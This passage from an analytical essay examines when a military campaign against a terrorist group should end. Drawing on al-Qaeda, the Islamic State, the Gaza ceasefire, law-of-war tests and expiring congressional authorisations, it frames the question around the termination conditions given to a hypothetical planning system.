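|---|---|---|
| Leaders killed | Deputies take over | Every vacancy produces a new target |
| Attacks below a threshold | The group rests or moves abroad | One small faction can keep the count up |
| Territory retaken | Fighters go underground | Remote areas keep changing hands |
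| Agreement signed | A faction rejects it, or the signatories keep their weapons | Nobody can sign for everyone |

In November 2012 Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, combined the first two in a speech about al-Qaeda, which Wittes (2012) published as *Jeh Johnson Speech at the Oxford Union*. Johnson foresaw a "tipping point", when the United States had killed or captured so many of al-Qaeda's leaders and operatives that the group could no longer "attempt or launch a strategic attack" on the country. Police and intelligence agencies would then take over, with the military in reserve. He did not expect al-Qaeda to surrender or sign a treaty, and he thought the United States could not capture or kill every member.

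Johnson did not define a strategic attack, and the word "attempt" means a single failed plot could keep the war going. The enemy also changed in 2014, when al-Qaeda disowned its former Iraqi branch, which became the Islamic State and seized Mosul. The Manila Times (2015) reported that terrorist groups had spread by the following year. A planner told to destroy al-Qaeda could have reported success while its offshoot was capturing cities, but it might never finish if the order also covered every offshoot.

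Johnson warned that the war would be endless if al-Qaeda recruited people faster than the United States could kill or capture them. Suppose a group recruits 600 people a year regardless of its losses, plus 0.8 for each member it loses. If A removes 2,000 members a year, the group gains 2,200 and grows. If A removes 4,000, the group gains 3,800 and shrinks. But if each loss brings in 1.1 recruits, every additional strike makes the group larger. The planner can't tell which of these is happening from the number of dead fighters alone, so it also needs an estimate of recruitment.

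According to Cronin, killing leaders works best against young, hierarchical groups that depend on one person and have no obvious successor. The Islamic State did not fit that description. Its enemies killed four successive leaders between 2019 and 2023, and it named a replacement each time.

The Islamic State lost the last of its territory in Syria when US-backed forces took the village of Baghuz in March 2019. Less than a month later, bombers who had pledged loyalty to it killed more than 250 people in Sri Lanka, and in March 2024 gunmen killed more than 140 at a concert hall near Moscow in an attack it claimed. The US military counted 153 attacks that the group claimed in Iraq and Syria in the first half of 2024, a pace that would more than double the total for 2023. Still, losing its territory ended the group's rule over millions of people and took away most of its tax and oil revenue.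 "Territory retaken" was therefore a reasonable condition for ending the ground campaign, but not for ending surveillance.

A low attack count can also mislead. If a group carries out one major attack every two years on average, and the attacks come at random, it will go a year without one 61 percent of the time. The planner would need to see about six quiet years before chance became an unlikely explanation for the lull.

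The Gaza ceasefire is a test of the fourth condition. After it began on October 10, 2025, Hamas released the last 20 living hostages within days, and Israel recovered the last body in January 2026. Both sides could check those terms. The American plan also required Hamas to disarm, but Hamas had accepted only the first phase. When the United States announced the second phase in January, Hamas still had weapons and Israel still held about half the territory. Gaza's health ministry reported that Israeli fire had killed more than 400 people between the ceasefire and the end of 2025, while Israel said it was responding to violations, including attacks on its soldiers.

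Walter's argument explains part of the deadlock. The plan offered an amnesty to Hamas members who gave up their weapons, and in November the UN Security Council authorised an international force. But that force was supposed to help disarm Hamas, not to protect it from Israel or from the rival Palestinian clans it had been fighting. Hamas may also have wanted to keep its weapons to rule Gaza or fight Israel again, and no guarantee would remove those motives. A planner that counted the war as over once the agreement was signed would have left an armed enemy in place. Waiting for complete disarmament would not have worked either, because it could never be verified. The planner should track the hostages, the withdrawal and the weapons separately, and let officials decide which failures justify more fighting.

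### When the law treats the war as over

Under the law of war, a government may attack enemy fighters because they belong to the enemy force and may detain them without a criminal trial. Once the conflict ends, much stricter rules on killing and detention apply. Lawyers disagree about when a conflict with an armed group ends.

In the Tadić case of 1995, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an armed conflict exists when there is protracted violence between a government and an organised group, and that the law of war then applies until there is a peaceful settlement. Read literally, this means a war with a group that never settles could last forever. Some scholars would consider the conflict over once the violence or the group's organisation falls below the level that started it, but the law could then stop applying during each lull and apply again when fighting resumed. The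 International Committee of the Red Cross takes a middle position, considering the conflict over when one side has ceased to exist, or when fighting has stopped with no real risk that it will resume. The second test requires predicting whether fighting will resume.

Lawyers also disagree about whether there is a single worldwide conflict with al-Qaeda. Johnson said all three branches of the US government had endorsed treating the campaign as an armed conflict. The Red Cross assesses each group and each country separately, so a conflict could end in one country and continue in another. Johnson left open what would happen to prisoners. He said the military's authority to detain generally ends with the "cessation of active hostilities", but noted that the Allies had delayed the release of some German prisoners after the Second World War.

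None of these tests determines when a planner should stop, because they establish whether the fighting has ended rather than whether it should end. The planner's own strikes may help keep the violence above the legal threshold. The planner should therefore record the conflict's legal status, as determined by government lawyers, separately from its own termination condition.

### Authorisations that expire

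The authorisation for military force that Congress passed three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001 has no end date and names no group. Successive administrations have applied it to the Islamic State, which did not exist under that name in 2001. The 2002 authorisation for war against Iraq stayed in force until Congress repealed it in December 2025, more than two decades after Saddam Hussein's government fell. The first Trump administration cited it to justify killing an Iranian general in 2020.

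An authorisation with an expiry date ends the campaign unless the legislature votes to continue it. President Barack Obama proposed a three-year limit for the war against the Islamic State in 2015, but Congress never voted on it. Legislators who avoid difficult votes may leave the government to rely on an older law, which is one danger of a deadline. Renewal can also become routine. Germany's parliament approved the country's deployment in Afghanistan for about a year at a time until 2021. An enemy may also wait for the deadline, as the Taliban had reason to do before the troop withdrawals of 2014.

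A permanent authorisation avoids a sudden halt mid-operation and gives the enemy no date to wait for. But against a group that cannot surrender, it means nothing outside the government ever forces a review. A dated authorisation therefore seems the better default, provided it lets commanders defend their troops and gives them time to withdraw safely.

The planner could make renewal less automatic by reporting what it predicted a year earlier and what happened. The authorisation should name the groups and countries it covers, so that adding an offshoot requires a new vote. Officials could also test Johnson's handover to the police on a small scale, by suspending strikes in one province for six months while surveillance continues. If attacks and recruitment rose no more there than in similar provinces, the case for military force would be weaker everywhere. However, the group might stay quiet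 on purpose during the test, and if it attacked instead, people could die.
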